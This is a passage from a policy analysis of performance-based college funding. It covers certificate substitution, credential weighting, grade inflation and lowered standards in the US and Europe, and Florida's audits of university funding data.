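The increase also has other possible explanations. In the same years, Boeing opened a large job training program with 12-week certificate courses at Edmonds Community College, and the number of certificates the college awarded grew fivefold. In a 2010 study that Li and Kennedy cite, the state's college board attributed part of the statewide growth to better record-keeping and found that the growth was concentrated in fields that led to better-paid jobs. The initiative's payments also came to less than 1 percent of the colleges' operating budget, so either colleges will change what they award for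 very little money or much of the increase had other causes.

The state changed the rule so that, from December 2012, a short certificate earned points only if it led to a middle- or higher-wage job or to a more advanced credential, according to *State performance funding falling short in student retention and degree completion* (2015), a release from the American Educational Research Association.

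### Tennessee, the universities and STEM awards

Tennessee has the clearest rise in certificates, but its associate degrees don't seem to have fallen. The Conversation's *Racial gaps in college graduation widened under funding model*, written by researchers who studied the policy, reports that it increased associate degrees among white and Asian students but not among Black, Hispanic or Native American students, for whom it had no effect. The certificates therefore look more like additions to degrees than replacements for them, though some students may still have earned a certificate instead of a degree.

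The increase doesn't seem to have continued either. Veach (2025), in *Non-degree Credentials Primer*, counts 14,779 short certificates from Tennessee's community colleges over the six years to 2023–24, or about 2,460 a year. The total for 2023–24 was 2,457, including 943 in health and related programs, where certificates tend to pay relatively well.

Four-year universities under high stakes also opened more short certificate programs and awarded more short certificates, even though their formulas typically paid for bachelor's degrees. A plausible explanation is that they wanted other income. When state money becomes less predictable and bachelor's degrees are hard to increase, a university can sell short courses to working adults and keep the tuition. The certificates earned nothing under the formula, so awarding them can't have been gaming in the ordinary sense. Some community colleges may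 also have wanted the tuition, which would explain why Ohio's short certificates could rise without a payment for them. If so, lowering the weight on certificates wouldn't remove the incentive, because it comes from the uncertainty of state funding.

Bonuses for science and technology awards at two-year colleges give weaker evidence of substitution. Sultana found no average change in these awards, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of two thirds to a doubling. In the year-by-year estimates, medium-length awards rose by 2 to 3 percent in the first two years, fell back in the third and were up 4 percent in the fifth. Long awards moved in roughly the opposite direction. Sultana calls the results "suggestive rather than causal." They don't show colleges choosing the awards that cost least to provide, because the shortest awards jumped at first but were down 5 percent by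 the fifth year.

### When a short certificate serves the student

Replacing degrees with shorter credentials matters only if the shorter credentials are worth less to students, and on average they are. Li and Kennedy summarize four state studies of earnings, published in 2014 and 2015, which show small or negative returns to short certificates and mostly large returns to associate degrees.

| State | Short certificate, women | Short certificate, men | Associate degree, women | Associate degree, men |
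|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | +7% | +5% | +56% | +24% |
| Michigan | none | none | +39% | +13% |
| North Carolina | −$347 a quarter | −$279 a quarter | +61% | +25% |
| Washington | −3% | none | +6% | +2% |

These averages hide large differences between fields. In Washington, men with a short certificate in protective services, such as policing or firefighting, earned 22 percent more. The estimated gain also depends on which certificates count as short. Li and Kennedy cite a Michigan study as finding no gain from certificates of less than a semester, while Research for Action cites the same study for a gain of $5,200 a year among men with short certificates. Slaughter and Ortagus also note that the value of short credentials to employers varies substantially.

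Whether a short certificate benefits a student depends on what the student would have done otherwise. In Kentucky, a short certificate raised earnings by about $300 a quarter, while an associate degree raised them by $2,363 for women and $1,484 for men. If a student has an 80 percent chance of finishing the certificate, the expected gain is $240 a quarter. The expected gain from the degree is larger for a woman with more than about a 10 percent chance of finishing it, or a man with more than about a 16 percent chance. These thresholds ignore the extra tuition and the wages that students give up during a longer program, so the real ones are higher. Even so, a college that moves a student with a 30 percent chance of finishing an associate degree into an average short certificate is probably doing that student a disservice.

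A short certificate makes more sense for someone who has no time for a degree and wants a job that requires the training, such as emergency medical technician. It can also be a good first step if its credits count toward a degree, as "stackable" credentials are meant to do, but Research for Action found little evidence so far that these work. One study it cites found that they motivated students to go on to further credentials, but with limited gains in pay.

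### Weights by length and cost

The obvious remedy is to pay colleges less for shorter credentials. In 2018, 21 states paid community colleges for certificates, according to Research for Action. Eight of them counted a certificate as 0.1 to 0.67 of a degree, including Arkansas at 0.5 and Colorado at 0.25. The other 13 weighted certificates and degrees equally.

A weight of a quarter matches the length of a 15-credit certificate and would equalize the payment per credit if every student finished. But in the example at the start of this section, the certificate would still bring in about $62 per credit and the degree $31, because so many students leave the degree program before the college earns anything for them. The weight would have to fall to an eighth to make the two equal. A weight that low would be unfair to colleges that provide good short training, and it would depend on a completion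 rate that the state wants to change.

Paying for progress toward a degree addresses the problem more directly. Suppose the state pays $1,000 for every 15 credits a student completes toward a degree and $1,000 for each certificate. A full degree still earns the college $4,000. The 30 graduates bring in $120,000, and the 70 students who leave after 30 credits bring in $140,000. The degree program now earns about $67 per credit and the certificate about $62, so the college has no financial reason to prefer the certificate.

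The drawback of paying for every block of credits is that the state nearly returns to paying for enrollment, and the college gets nothing extra when a student graduates. As a compromise, a state can pay for milestones and add a larger payment for the degree, as Tennessee does. The state also has to choose the milestones carefully, since a payment at 15 quarter credits, as in Washington, can reward a program that ends there.

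Weighting by length also gives colleges a reason to make programs longer than necessary. If each additional credit raises the payment, a college can extend a 24-credit certificate to 30 credits without teaching anything more that employers want. Sultana suggests paying according to what the college invests in a credential, with larger rewards for longer programs. Cost weights protect expensive courses, such as welding or nursing, that a formula based on credits alone might discourage. But they also weaken colleges' incentive to control costs.

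States have tried other limits. In 2018, seven required certificates to have a minimum length, from 9 credits in Nevada to 30 in Ohio and Utah. Seven paid only for certain fields or types of certificate, and seven restricted payment when a student earned several awards in the same year. For example, if a student earned a certificate on the way to an associate degree, New Mexico paid only for the degree. Under that rule, colleges can still award certificates automatically, but they receive no extra funding for doing so.

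None of the studies here tests these remedies separately. Most national studies rely on federal data, which group all certificates of less than 30 credits together and count certificates students earn on the way to a degree. Research for Action points out that these data include many certificates that a state's formula never paid for. The arguments for particular weights therefore rest mostly on arithmetic.

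### Texas's test of value

Since 2023, Texas has paid its community colleges for "credentials of value," a standard that the state's coordinating board also wants to apply to universities. Roughly, a credential meets the standard if its typical graduate earns more over ten years than the typical high school graduate by an amount that exceeds the credential's cost.

Suppose a certificate costs $3,000, including the wages a student gives up while studying, and raises earnings by $1,200 a year. Its net gain over ten years is $9,000, so it passes the test. An associate degree that costs $30,000 and raises earnings by $6,000 a year also passes, with a net gain of $30,000 over the same period. The test excludes credentials that leave students worse off, which is valuable given the results from North Carolina. But it doesn't stop a college from replacing the degree with the certificate, even though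 the student would then gain $21,000 less.

The test is also easier for cheap credentials to pass, because the certificate needs to raise earnings by only a little over $300 a year, while the degree needs to raise them by more than $3,000. A fixed earnings threshold is the same whatever the credential costs. Public News Service (2025) describes one used by the Lumina Foundation, which funds efforts to raise college attainment. Its measure counts credentials only for people who earn at least 15 percent more than the median high school graduate. If that median is $35,000, the threshold is $5,250 above it. The degree in the example would qualify and the certificate would not, but an expensive degree that never repaid its cost could also qualify.

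The two measures, like the minimum-wage baseline for Texas's technical colleges, do not account for what the same people would have earned without the credential. A certificate course for experienced electricians could pass either test without raising their pay. Texas also has to judge a new credential by the earnings of earlier graduates, which may be a poor guide if colleges expand the program faster than employers hire.

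A state could combine a value test with weights based on credential length. The test would exclude credentials with little value, and the weights would reduce the incentive to choose the shorter of two credentials that pass. The test would also limit the padding that weights encourage, because every unnecessary credit raises the cost that graduates have to earn back.

The growth of more than 22 percent in Texas credentials, which outran the state's budget, is weak evidence that the new formula works. There is no comparison group, and certificates were already increasing nationally before the formula. Public colleges nationwide awarded 58 percent more certificates and 49 percent more associate degrees in 2016–17 than in 2007–08. The Texas figure also doesn't show whether the additional credentials were short or long, or what their holders now earn.

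Some early signs suggest that students are getting better support. Sultana notes that the new formula guarantees rural colleges a fixed base of funding, and that Austin Community College has used surplus money from the formula to offer free tuition since fall 2024. Within a year, the college reported that more students were staying enrolled. Free tuition could have had this effect under any formula, but the college needed the surplus money to offer it.

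## Keeping the standard of the degree from falling

Lowered standards are the hardest side effect of performance-based funding to detect, because the college that earns money for each graduate also decides who passes. If a college makes a degree easier to earn, the state's records show only an increase in degrees, whereas a switch from degrees to certificates would be visible in the same records.

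A small cut in the pass mark can noticeably increase a college's funding. Suppose 1,000 students take a final examination that they must pass to graduate, and their marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 marks out of 100. If 60 percent pass, the pass mark is about 0.25 standard deviations below the average. Lowering it by 1.5 marks, a tenth of a standard deviation, raises the pass rate to about 63.8 percent. If the college receives $10,000 per degree, the 38 extra graduates bring in $380,000.

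The college has admitted the same students and spent the same money, so its admissions and spending data don't change. Its pass rate rises, but it would have risen by exactly the same amount if better teaching had raised every student's mark by a tenth of a standard deviation. In a class of 60, chance alone typically moves the pass rate by about 6 points either way, so a single instructor might not notice a 4-point rise.

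Small changes also add up across courses. If a degree requires five courses, 90 percent of students pass each one, and the results are independent, 59 percent pass all five. If each instructor lowers the pass mark by a tenth of a standard deviation, nearly 65 percent do.

### What staff saw and what they feared

In the interviews at 18 colleges in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee, 18 people told Lahr and colleagues that they had observed academic standards weakening, and another 41 feared this would happen.

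| Way of weakening standards | Observed | Feared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier grading or coursework | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| Fewer degree requirements | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Less time in remedial courses | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Grade forgiveness policies | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Advising students into easier courses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The people interviewed mostly feared grade inflation, but most of the changes they had actually seen were cuts in degree requirements. Grade inflation may have been rare, or it may have been harder to see. A college publishes its degree requirements, so anyone on campus can learn that a course has been dropped. A professor who grades more generously may not notice the change, and would be unlikely to tell a researcher about it. The interviews can't show which explanation is right.

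Some of the fears were based on rumor. A senior administrator at an Ohio community college had heard that other colleges planned to abolish failing grades, but conceded that perhaps none actually did. A faculty member at an Ohio university said that the university publicly discussed which courses had high failure rates and praised those with low ones as promoting student success, though nobody had ordered professors to pass more students. State payments could plausibly influence grading in this way. But a university also needs to know which courses many students fail, because some may be badly taught.

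Remedial courses raise the same difficulty. Lahr and colleagues think colleges should generally move students through these courses faster, because many students never get out of remediation. But an academic dean in Tennessee described pressure from administrators to shorten remedial mathematics regardless of what individual students needed.

Of the 59 people, 58 percent were faculty, deans or senior academic officers. The team didn't interview adjunct instructors, who teach many courses on short contracts and may feel the most pressure. Their rehiring depends heavily on student evaluations, which tend to be better when grades are higher.

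### Indiana's 60-credit rule

The clearest reported change was at Indiana's community colleges. The system told advisers to make sure students received an associate degree once they had 60 credits, even if they had changed majors. It also removed courses from programs that required more than 60 credits. Central office officials said both changes were a response to performance-based funding. "We award the degree and they are out of here," one explained, adding that students could stay for more classes if they wished. Several of the 11 observed cuts in degree requirements come from this one policy, so there were fewer than 11 separate decisions.

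Whether the policy lowered the standard depends on what students no longer had to learn. Awarding a degree to someone who completed an accounting program but never applied for the diploma only removes an obstacle. A degree awarded for 60 credits of introductory courses in four different fields represents as many hours of study as the accounting degree but less advanced knowledge.

The cuts to longer programs are also ambiguous. A program that goes from 66 credits to 60 may have dropped two courses that repeated what students had learned elsewhere, which saves graduates time and tuition at no loss, or it may have lowered the standard by dropping a statistics course that later courses assume. The number of credits is the same in both cases, so the state would have to look at what graduates can do. For example, it could compare the university grades of students who transferred before and after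 the change, in courses that build on the ones the college dropped.

A faculty dean at an Indiana university worried that the university was encouraging students to finish when some wanted to take longer and develop their own research. Those students may still meet the old standard, so a comparison with that standard would miss any learning they lost by finishing sooner.

### Rising grades in American colleges

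To blame a formula for lowered standards, researchers have to show that standards fell and that the formula caused the fall. The best American evidence is about the first point. *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (Denning, Eide and colleagues, 2022) reports that the six-year graduation rate rose from 52.0 percent for students who entered college in 1991 to 59.7 percent for those who entered in 2010, and attributes much of the rise to easier grading.

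Two national surveys followed the high school classes of 1992 and 2004. Between the two classes, the share of college entrants who earned a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school rose from 48.7 to 52.5 percent. Given the changes in students' preparation and backgrounds, in student-faculty ratios and in the types of college they attended, the share would have been expected to fall by 1.9 points. Average first-year grades rose from 2.44 to 2.65 on the four-point scale, although the later students had done slightly worse on mathematics tests in high school.

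Higher grades can raise graduation directly, because colleges commonly dismiss students whose average stays below about 2.0. Higher grades may also persuade discouraged students to stay. When Denning and colleagues added first-year grades to their calculation, grades accounted for 3.6 points of the 3.8-point rise in graduation, or 95 percent. But other factors were pulling graduation down, so about 1.3 points of the rise remain unexplained. The calculation also shows only that grades and graduation rose together as they would if grades were the cause.

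Grades could have risen because students were learning more, so the researchers tested that explanation in two other datasets. At nine large public universities, first-year grades rose by 0.019 points a year between 1990 and 2000. Among students with the same test scores, home zip code, major and first-semester courses, grades still rose by 0.014 points a year.

The stronger test comes from a public liberal arts college that often reused final exams in two required science courses. Between 2001 and 2012, nine of the twelve finals in each course were identical to one from another year. Among students with the same score on the same exam, course grades rose by about 0.06 points with each later year of entry. The final counted for only 20 to 26 percent of the course grade, so later students may have done better in the rest of the course. Still, we are unlikely to get much more direct evidence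 of a falling grading standard. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from a single college, whose graduation rate is above 80 percent.

Denning and colleagues suggest performance-based funding as one possible motive for higher grades but don't test it. Graduation rose mostly at public colleges, which fits that explanation. But except at for-profits, grades rose at every type of college, including private colleges that state formulas don't cover. The timing doesn't fit either, since few states had funded programs before 2010. State formulas may have added to the rise in grades, but they can't have caused most of it.

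Colleges have other reasons to grade generously. Departments that give higher grades attract more students, and enrollment funding already rewards colleges for keeping students who might otherwise fail out.

Denning and colleagues also don't assume that easier grading is bad overall. If employers want more graduates than colleges are producing, even somewhat less skilled graduates may be useful to them. Easier grading can also let students who only want to pass work less, while students who want a high average may work more because an hour of study now raises their grades more.

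### Two European formulas

The most direct test of whether a formula inflates grades comes from Germany. North Rhine-Westphalia was the first German state to tie university funding to performance, in 1993, and its formula paid partly for graduates. *Performance-related Funding of Universities* (Bauer and Grave, 2011) used student surveys from 1984 to 1997 and a difference-in-differences design to compare grades at two universities there, Bochum and Essen, with grades at universities in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg.

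They found no grade inflation. After they controlled for students' school grades, parents' education, field of study and other characteristics, the estimated effect was a fall of 0.033 on a six-point scale, with a standard error of 0.042 and a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.05. They also found no inflation among the lowest grades, where a lower pass mark should have the most effect.

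The result is less reassuring than the narrow interval suggests. The formula distributed only 0.1 percent of the universities' state funds in 1993 and 3 percent in 1997, when the data end. Only two universities were under the formula, so any other change at either one could have hidden an effect. A lower pass mark may also keep weak students enrolled who would otherwise have left, which pulls the average grade down and could hide inflation. The study is good evidence that a very small payment didn't quickly inflate grades, but it doesn't show what a large one would do.

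After a 1993 reform, Italy began distributing some state university funding by the number of examinations students passed relative to the number they should have taken, though about 90 percent of the funding still depended on past budgets in the short run. *Differential Grading Standards and University Funding* (Bagues, Sylos Labini and Zinovyeva, 2008) examines whether this formula rewarded the departments that taught best. It uses surveys of 61,844 people who graduated in 1995, 1998 and 2001, covering their school grades, family backgrounds and work three years after graduation.

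Within a department, students with higher grades did better afterward. But among otherwise similar graduates, those from departments with higher average grades were less likely to have a job and did no better in licensing exams for professions such as engineering. The most likely explanation is that those departments graded more generously.

The funding formula measured how many examinations students passed on schedule. In departments where students passed more of them on schedule, graduates were less likely to be employed and less likely to hold a job that required a degree. The measure had no significant relationship with wages or success in licensing examinations. Bagues and colleagues conclude that the formula favored universities with lower standards.

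Their study doesn't test whether the formula caused any department to lower its standards. Grading may have varied just as much before 1993, and students may have differed in ways the survey didn't record. But the finding is troubling even if no department changed its grading, because a formula that pays for passes moves money from strict departments to lenient ones.

### The Inholland diplomas

The stakes were far higher in the Netherlands. In July 2010 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Inholland, a group of publicly funded colleges, too readily awarded diplomas to students who had fallen behind in a media and entertainment management program. The article led the Inspectie, the Dutch education inspectorate, to investigate. Inspectors examined five programs and found four so poor that they risked losing accreditation, according to DutchNews' *InHolland colleges in trouble over ‘unworthy’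 degrees* (2011). Between 20 and 25 percent of the students in these programs had received degrees without meeting the standard.

Inholland had a strong financial reason to graduate students who had fallen behind. The Dutch state secretary for education told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that colleges like Inholland received about 60 to 80 percent of their teaching funds when they awarded a bachelor's diploma. Suppose a degree brings in €24,000, and 70 percent of it arrives with the diploma. By the time a student is stuck on the final project, the college has done nearly all the teaching, but it gets the remaining €16,800 only if the student graduates.

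However, the first inquiry, by a committee under former Maastricht mayor Gerd Leers, concluded that Inholland's management board had not known what was happening and that financial motives were not involved, as DutchNews' *College was lax about ‘slow track’ degrees* (2010) reported. This counts against the board having set out to collect diploma payments. A less direct influence, such as pressure on a program to improve its graduation figures, is harder to rule out, but it remains a guess.

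The inspectorate's national report, *Alternatieve afstudeertrajecten en de bewaking van het eindniveau in het hoger onderwijs* (2011), noted that the possible abuses reported in late 2010 mainly concerned publicly funded colleges. That fits a funding motive but is weak evidence for one, because those colleges also teach most of the students.

The same national rules covered the Hogeschool van Amsterdam, where a newspaper alleged that intimidation and mismanagement might have affected the degrees of 15,000 students. *No evidence of fraud with degrees at Amsterdam's hbo college* (DutchNews, 2012) reports that inspectors found no evidence that the college had wrongly awarded any degrees, though they wanted to look further into two programs. So a large payment at graduation didn't corrupt every college that received it. Inholland clearly had weak control over its standards, but the evidence that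 the funding formula caused this is circumstantial.

The government reduced the incentive anyway, cutting the share of teaching funds that depended on the diploma to about 20 percent from January 2011, partly so that funding would better match the work colleges have to do. In the example, the payment for the stuck student's diploma falls from €16,800 to €4,800. The state secretary added that what had happened at Inholland was unacceptable under any funding model.

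### Three states and their safeguards

Officials in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee all expected that performance-based funding might weaken standards, but the states prepared for this differently. Tennessee kept its 1979 bonus program as a check on quality when it rewrote its main formula in 2010. Ohio relied mainly on the professionalism of its faculty, though it could also search its data for unexplained spikes in grades or completions. Lahr and colleagues found no evidence that Indiana took any steps to protect standards.

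Tennessee's program still rewards colleges for accreditation, outside reviews and students' scores on tests of general education and their major fields. A college that passes students who have learned too little should therefore lose points eventually, but the penalty is small. In 1979 the two kinds of test together carried 40 of the 100 points. At that weight they would now account for about 2 percent of the state's funding formula, while the outcomes that a college can raise by passing more students account for 80 percent. The program is more useful for the information it provides than for the penalty it imposes. If scores fall while graduations rise, the commission has a reason to investigate.

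Colleges widely criticized the program's test of general education, and Lahr and colleagues recommend that states choose such tests together with faculty. They also cite a 2000 dissertation that reported grade inflation at a Tennessee community college under the 1979 program.

Ohio has some reason to rely on the faculty. The state's payments are far removed from the classroom, which probably weakened the formulas' effect on graduation but also protects grading. Many professors would also resist an instruction to pass weak students.

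But professors can protect standards only if they have a say in them. Seven people told Lahr and colleagues that faculty had lost influence over academic decisions, and five of them were in Ohio. At one community college in the study, a committee had spent months planning a redesign of remedial education when its coordinator announced that the vice president had already decided. An academic dean there thought the vice president wanted to improve success rates right away.

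Looking for spikes would catch a college that suddenly stopped failing students but would probably miss a gradual change. If a department with a 60 percent pass rate lowers its pass mark by 0.02 standard deviations each year, the rate rises by less than one percentage point a year, but after five years the total change is the same as in the first example. The grade inflation that Denning and colleagues found was similarly gradual.

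The interviews don't show clearly which approach worked best.

| | Tennessee | Ohio | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | Tests and program reviews | Faculty professionalism | None known |
| Base state funding tied to results | About four fifths | About four fifths | 6% |
| People interviewed | 72 | 79 | 71 |
| People who raised weaker standards | 15 | 28 | 12 |

The number of concerns doesn't show how well Tennessee's safeguard worked. Tennessee had slightly more concerns than Indiana, which had no such safeguard, but it also tied far more money to results, and without its quality program it might have had many more. The ranking of the two states also depends on whom one counts. The 12 people in Indiana all worked at individual colleges, and adding those in the community college system's central office brings the total to 16, one more than in Tennessee.

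Ohio is a closer match for Tennessee on stakes, and almost twice as many people there raised the issue. But Ohio was revising its formula during the interviews, which probably raised its total, as it did for tighter admission, so the difference may not mean that Tennessee's program helped. Most of what people in Ohio described was also only a fear. Going by the interviews that Lahr and colleagues list, about five of Ohio's 28 reports were of something that had already happened, compared with five or six of Tennessee's 15, so Tennessee did no better on that count.

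### Measuring learning from outside

A state can check a college's standards with an independent measure of the goal, one that the college neither produces nor earns money from. Tennessee's tests are only partly independent. The college doesn't set the standard on a national test, but the state pays colleges for their scores, which gives them a reason to coach students for it. Students may also not try very hard if the result doesn't affect their grades, and a college could then raise its scores by persuading them to try harder.

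Even a good test can miss a small drop in the standard. In the example at the start of this section, the college lowered its pass mark by a tenth of a standard deviation and 38 more students graduated. Suppose the state gives all the graduates an outside test whose scores correlate at 0.7 with the college's own marks. Most of the graduates would have passed under the old mark too, so the average score falls by only about 0.04 standard deviations. The state would need to test roughly 7,000 graduates before the change and 7,000 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

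A larger drop is much easier to detect. If the college lowered the pass mark by half a standard deviation, 77 percent of students would pass instead of 60, and fewer than 400 graduates in each group would be enough to detect it. Outside tests can expose serious problems at a single college, but a state can probably detect slow decline only by combining many colleges or years. The state would also have to keep the test equally difficult. The simplest way is to reuse examinations, as the science courses did. A state could repeat a small set of secret questions each year, as long as nobody leaked them.

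Licensing examinations have two advantages over a general test. Students take them seriously because their careers depend on them, and someone other than the college sets the pass mark. The pass mark makes them more sensitive to weak graduates than an average score is. If a licensing examination perfectly measured the same knowledge as the college's own assessment and used the college's old pass mark, every graduate would have passed before the change, and 6 percent would fail after it.

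The main limitation of licensing examinations is that they cover only some fields. In the Italian data, only 30 percent of degree courses had more than 60 percent of their graduates pass one, and most of those courses were in engineering and chemistry. Many graduates in other fields don't need a license, so a state that relied on these examinations would learn very little about the standard of degrees in subjects like history.

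Colleges can also influence who takes the examination. Suppose a college has 100 graduates, discourages the weakest 20 from trying, and sees 72 of the other 80 pass. It can advertise a pass rate of 90 percent, although only 72 percent of its graduates have earned a license. A state should therefore measure passes as a share of all graduates, or better still of all students who entered the program, since a college might also refuse to let weak students graduate. This measure still counts capable graduates against the college if they choose other work and never take the examination. Bagues and colleagues could not separate graduates who failed from those who never tried, because their survey recorded only who had passed.

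Accreditation covers far more fields, but it is a less direct measure of learning. Accreditors judge whether a program as a whole deserves recognition. They may look at its staff, curriculum and examination rules, which can all be sound on paper while instructors pass students who should fail. The Inholland programs were accredited while awarding degrees to students who had not met the standard. However, once inspectors had found the problem, the authorities could threaten the programs' accreditation.

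Bagues and colleagues recommend considering external examiners, as in Britain, where academics from other universities review a department's marking. External examiners can work in any field and can assess essays and projects that a standardized test can't. But Bagues and colleagues admit that objective outside judgments may be difficult and expensive to obtain. Examiners may also prefer to be lenient if colleagues will later review their own marking. Britain's experience is inconclusive. In a study of degrees from 1973 to 1993, certain universities consistently awarded more top degrees than the national average in all eight subjects studied. They may have had better students, or the examiners may have failed to keep standards equal.

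If examiners can't read everything, they should concentrate on the weakest passing work. In the example, 38 of the 638 graduates would have failed under the old pass mark. An examiner who reads 20 passing papers at random will find about one of theirs on average, and has a 29 percent chance of finding none. If the examiner reads the 20 passing papers with the lowest marks, all 20 will be from students who would previously have failed. The examiner would still need some papers from earlier years for comparison, so the college or the state has to keep them.

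## Checking the reported numbers and revising the formula

States pay colleges according to numbers the colleges produce themselves. A state can use an outside examination to check whether a degree still reflects the same standard, but it also needs to check whether students enrolled and graduated when the college said they did. It then has to revise the formula as colleges find its weaknesses. Florida's public universities have had to audit their funding data every year since 2014, and the results are public.

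For fiscal 2025–26, Florida distributed $645 million among its 12 public universities based on ten measures, including graduation rates and graduates' wages. Florida International University (FIU) ranked first and received about $73 million (Gonzalez, 2026, *Audit of Performance-Based Funding and Preeminent Metrics Data Integrity*).

Small changes in a university's score can be worth millions. Under the rules FIU (2026) set out for its trustees, a university gets its full share of the state's new money if its score holds steady or rises, or if it is among the top three. If the score falls two years in a row, the university may have to complete an improvement plan first. Florida Gulf Coast University had the lowest score and got $8 million of the new money, half its proportional share. The four universities with the highest scores divided the other half.

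### Who produces and checks the data

Staff in the admissions, registrar's and financial aid offices enter the data in the university's student system. A research office compiles the data into files, using definitions from the Florida Board of Governors, which oversees the universities. A data administrator appointed by the university's president runs the board's software checks, certifies the files and submits them. Board staff review each file and can send it back.

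Each university's own chief auditor then examines the process, and the president and the chair of the trustees sign a certification based on the audit, according to the Florida Board of Governors' *State University System of Florida Data Integrity Audits Summary* (2026). On the 2019 form, included in the Board's *Report on the Audit of Performance Based Funding Data Integrity*, presidents certified that policy changes "have not been made for the purposes of artificially inflating performance metrics."

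The auditors work for the university that gets the money, which is an obvious weakness. According to *Performance-Based Funding Data Integrity 2025* (Bryant, 2026), the president of the University of West Florida (UWF), who has to sign the certification, also approved the scope of the audit. Two universities hired an outside accounting firm for the 2019 round, but the firm only carried out a list of agreed procedures. At New College of Florida, it explicitly gave no opinion on whether the reporting process worked.

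### Where discretion enters

Even a graduation rate leaves room for judgment. UWF reported that 558 of the 1,037 students in its 2021 entering class graduated within four years, a rate of 53.8 percent. The class included only students who were new to college, started in the fall (or started in the summer and continued into the fall), and enrolled full time in their first semester. Universities can remove students who have died, become permanently disabled, or left for military service, foreign aid work or a religious mission.

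Removing even a few students from the count can noticeably change a graduation rate. If UWF had removed another 20 students who hadn't graduated, its rate would have risen to 54.9 percent, about the same as if 11 more students had graduated. UWF's auditor checked the documents behind the actual removals and found nothing wrong.

How universities classify their programs also matters, because Florida rewards degrees in fields the state considers strategic. At UWF the auditor found one program in the wrong category, but nobody had graduated from it that year.

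Timing and late corrections give universities more discretion. In the 2019 round, auditors at Florida State University found that four of 4,363 graduates were missing from the degree files because their degrees had come through late. The university correctly planned to add them in a later adjustment. But a university can also choose which mistakes to look for. Florida Gulf Coast submitted one file six business days late because administrators wanted to be sure the university "received every possible credit for its performance."

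Suppose a file contains 40 honest mistakes, half of them in the university's favor. If staff look only for missing credits, they will correct the 20 mistakes that hurt the university and leave the 20 that help it. Each correction is accurate, but the file now overstates the university's results. Auditors can look for this by checking whether the remaining errors mostly favor the university. At Florida State the errors went against the university, because the submitted data on credits and grades differed from its records for 48 students and gave a lower grade average in every case.

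### What the auditors test

In the 2026 round, FIU's auditors tested two of the ten measures. For one of them, the share of undergraduates with Pell Grants, they sampled 30 students from each relevant file and checked 13 pieces of data against the student system. They found no errors. Florida Atlantic University tests each measure once every three years, according to Iyamu's *Audit of University Performance-Based Funding Data Integrity FY2026* (2026).

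Samples of 30 are too small to catch rare errors reliably. Suppose 11 of the 558 students UWF counted as graduates, or 2 percent, hadn't graduated. That error would raise its reported graduation rate by about a point. A random sample of 30 would have about a 55 percent chance of including none of the 11. An auditor would need a sample of about 150 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. FIU's auditors also chose their samples by judgment rather than at random, and they warn that the results might not represent the rest of the data.

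UWF's auditor avoided this problem for the graduation rate by reconciling the whole class and all its degrees with the student system. That should catch nearly any mistake in copying or compiling the data, but not a false entry in the student system itself, because the file would match the system.

Outside records help with that. FIU also reports patents to the state for a separate award, and its auditors checked 30 of 170 patents against the federal patent office's records. Most student data, including grades, has no such outside record, so the best substitute is probably a log of who changed which record and when. FIU's auditors recommended in 2023 that the university regularly review these logs for suspicious changes. The university launched a tool to review them in July 2025, but in January 2026 the auditors found that it still had no formal process to make departments use the tool or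 to follow up on anything unusual. Management promised one by the end of July 2026.

### Twelve years of findings

Early audits turned up many problems, most of them administrative. The Florida Board of Governors' *Performance Based Funding Data Integrity Audits, Action Plans and Certifications Summary* (2015) lists problems at eight of the ten universities that had reported by then, usually late files, weak controls on data access, or poor written procedures. The 2016 summary lists problems at nine of eleven universities, including errors in UWF's grade averages. By the 2019 summary, the number had fallen to five of eleven, and none of the problems was significant. In March 2026 the board's inspector general reported that no university's auditors had found anything that affected the measures (Leftheris, *SUS Data Integrity Audit Results*, 2026).

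The universities have probably become better at reporting, since the early audits gave them specific problems to fix. But their auditors may also be checking less. FIU's auditors tested all ten measures in the first year and have tested only a selection since.

The overseer also makes mistakes. Auditors at Florida A&M University (FAMU) once found an error in how the board calculated one of the university's measures. Publishing the definitions and calculations lets the people who lose money from such an error look for it.

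### False reports and loose definitions

A university can raise its figures by lying to the state, for example by recording a student as a graduate when no degree was awarded. It can also raise them without lying. Florida's four-year graduation rate leaves out students who start part-time, so a university could encourage weaker freshmen to take a part-time load in their first semester.

An auditor who compares the records with the definitions would approve that rate, because every record would be accurate. Only the president's statement about artificially inflating the measures covers this kind of behavior, and it depends on the purpose of a policy, which is hard to audit. FIU's auditors reviewed a list of initiatives supplied by the university and thought none had that purpose. In one initiative, the university contacted more than 1,900 former students who had left with over 90 credits.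 More than 600 returned and 230 have graduated so far, which raises the count in the way the state would want.

Improving a measure's definition is often more practical than investigating motives. Florida has a second graduation rate for students who received a Pell Grant in their first year, including those who started part time, so a university gains nothing on that measure by steering Pell recipients into a lighter first semester.

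Documented falsification seems rare in performance-based funding. The Florida summaries list late files and coding errors but no invented graduates. Lahr and colleagues don't list false data among the main side effects that college staff described in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee, though 20 people described effects that the researchers grouped as "other."

This is fair evidence that falsification isn't widespread, but small-scale cases would be easy to miss. No national count seems to exist, and insiders with small samples do much of the checking. Iyamu notes that such an audit isn't guaranteed to detect fraud. Still, colleges have little reason to invent graduates, because doing so could end several careers and they can legally graduate more students by dropping a difficult requirement. Inholland, a college in the Netherlands, awarded real diplomas to students who hadn't earned them, so an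 auditor who checked only whether each diploma existed would have found nothing wrong.

### Timing the results in job training

Researchers have measured this kind of strategic reporting more directly in American job training. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a federal program of the 1980s and 1990s, local agencies trained unemployed people and could earn awards for meeting targets. The agencies had some choice over when a trainee officially left the program, and so over when the trainee's result counted.

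Suppose an agency earns an award if at least 60 percent of the trainees it reports this year have jobs. It has reported 100 people so far, 66 of them employed, and another 20 have finished training but are still looking for work. If it reports all 20 now, its rate falls to 55 percent and it misses the target. If it reports 10 and holds the other 10 until next year, its rate is exactly 60 percent.

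The incentive reverses in a bad year. If only 50 of the first 100 had found jobs, the agency could not win the award, so it might as well report all 20 unemployed trainees at once and start the next year without them. In both cases the agency has reported nothing false, but it has not helped anyone find a job.

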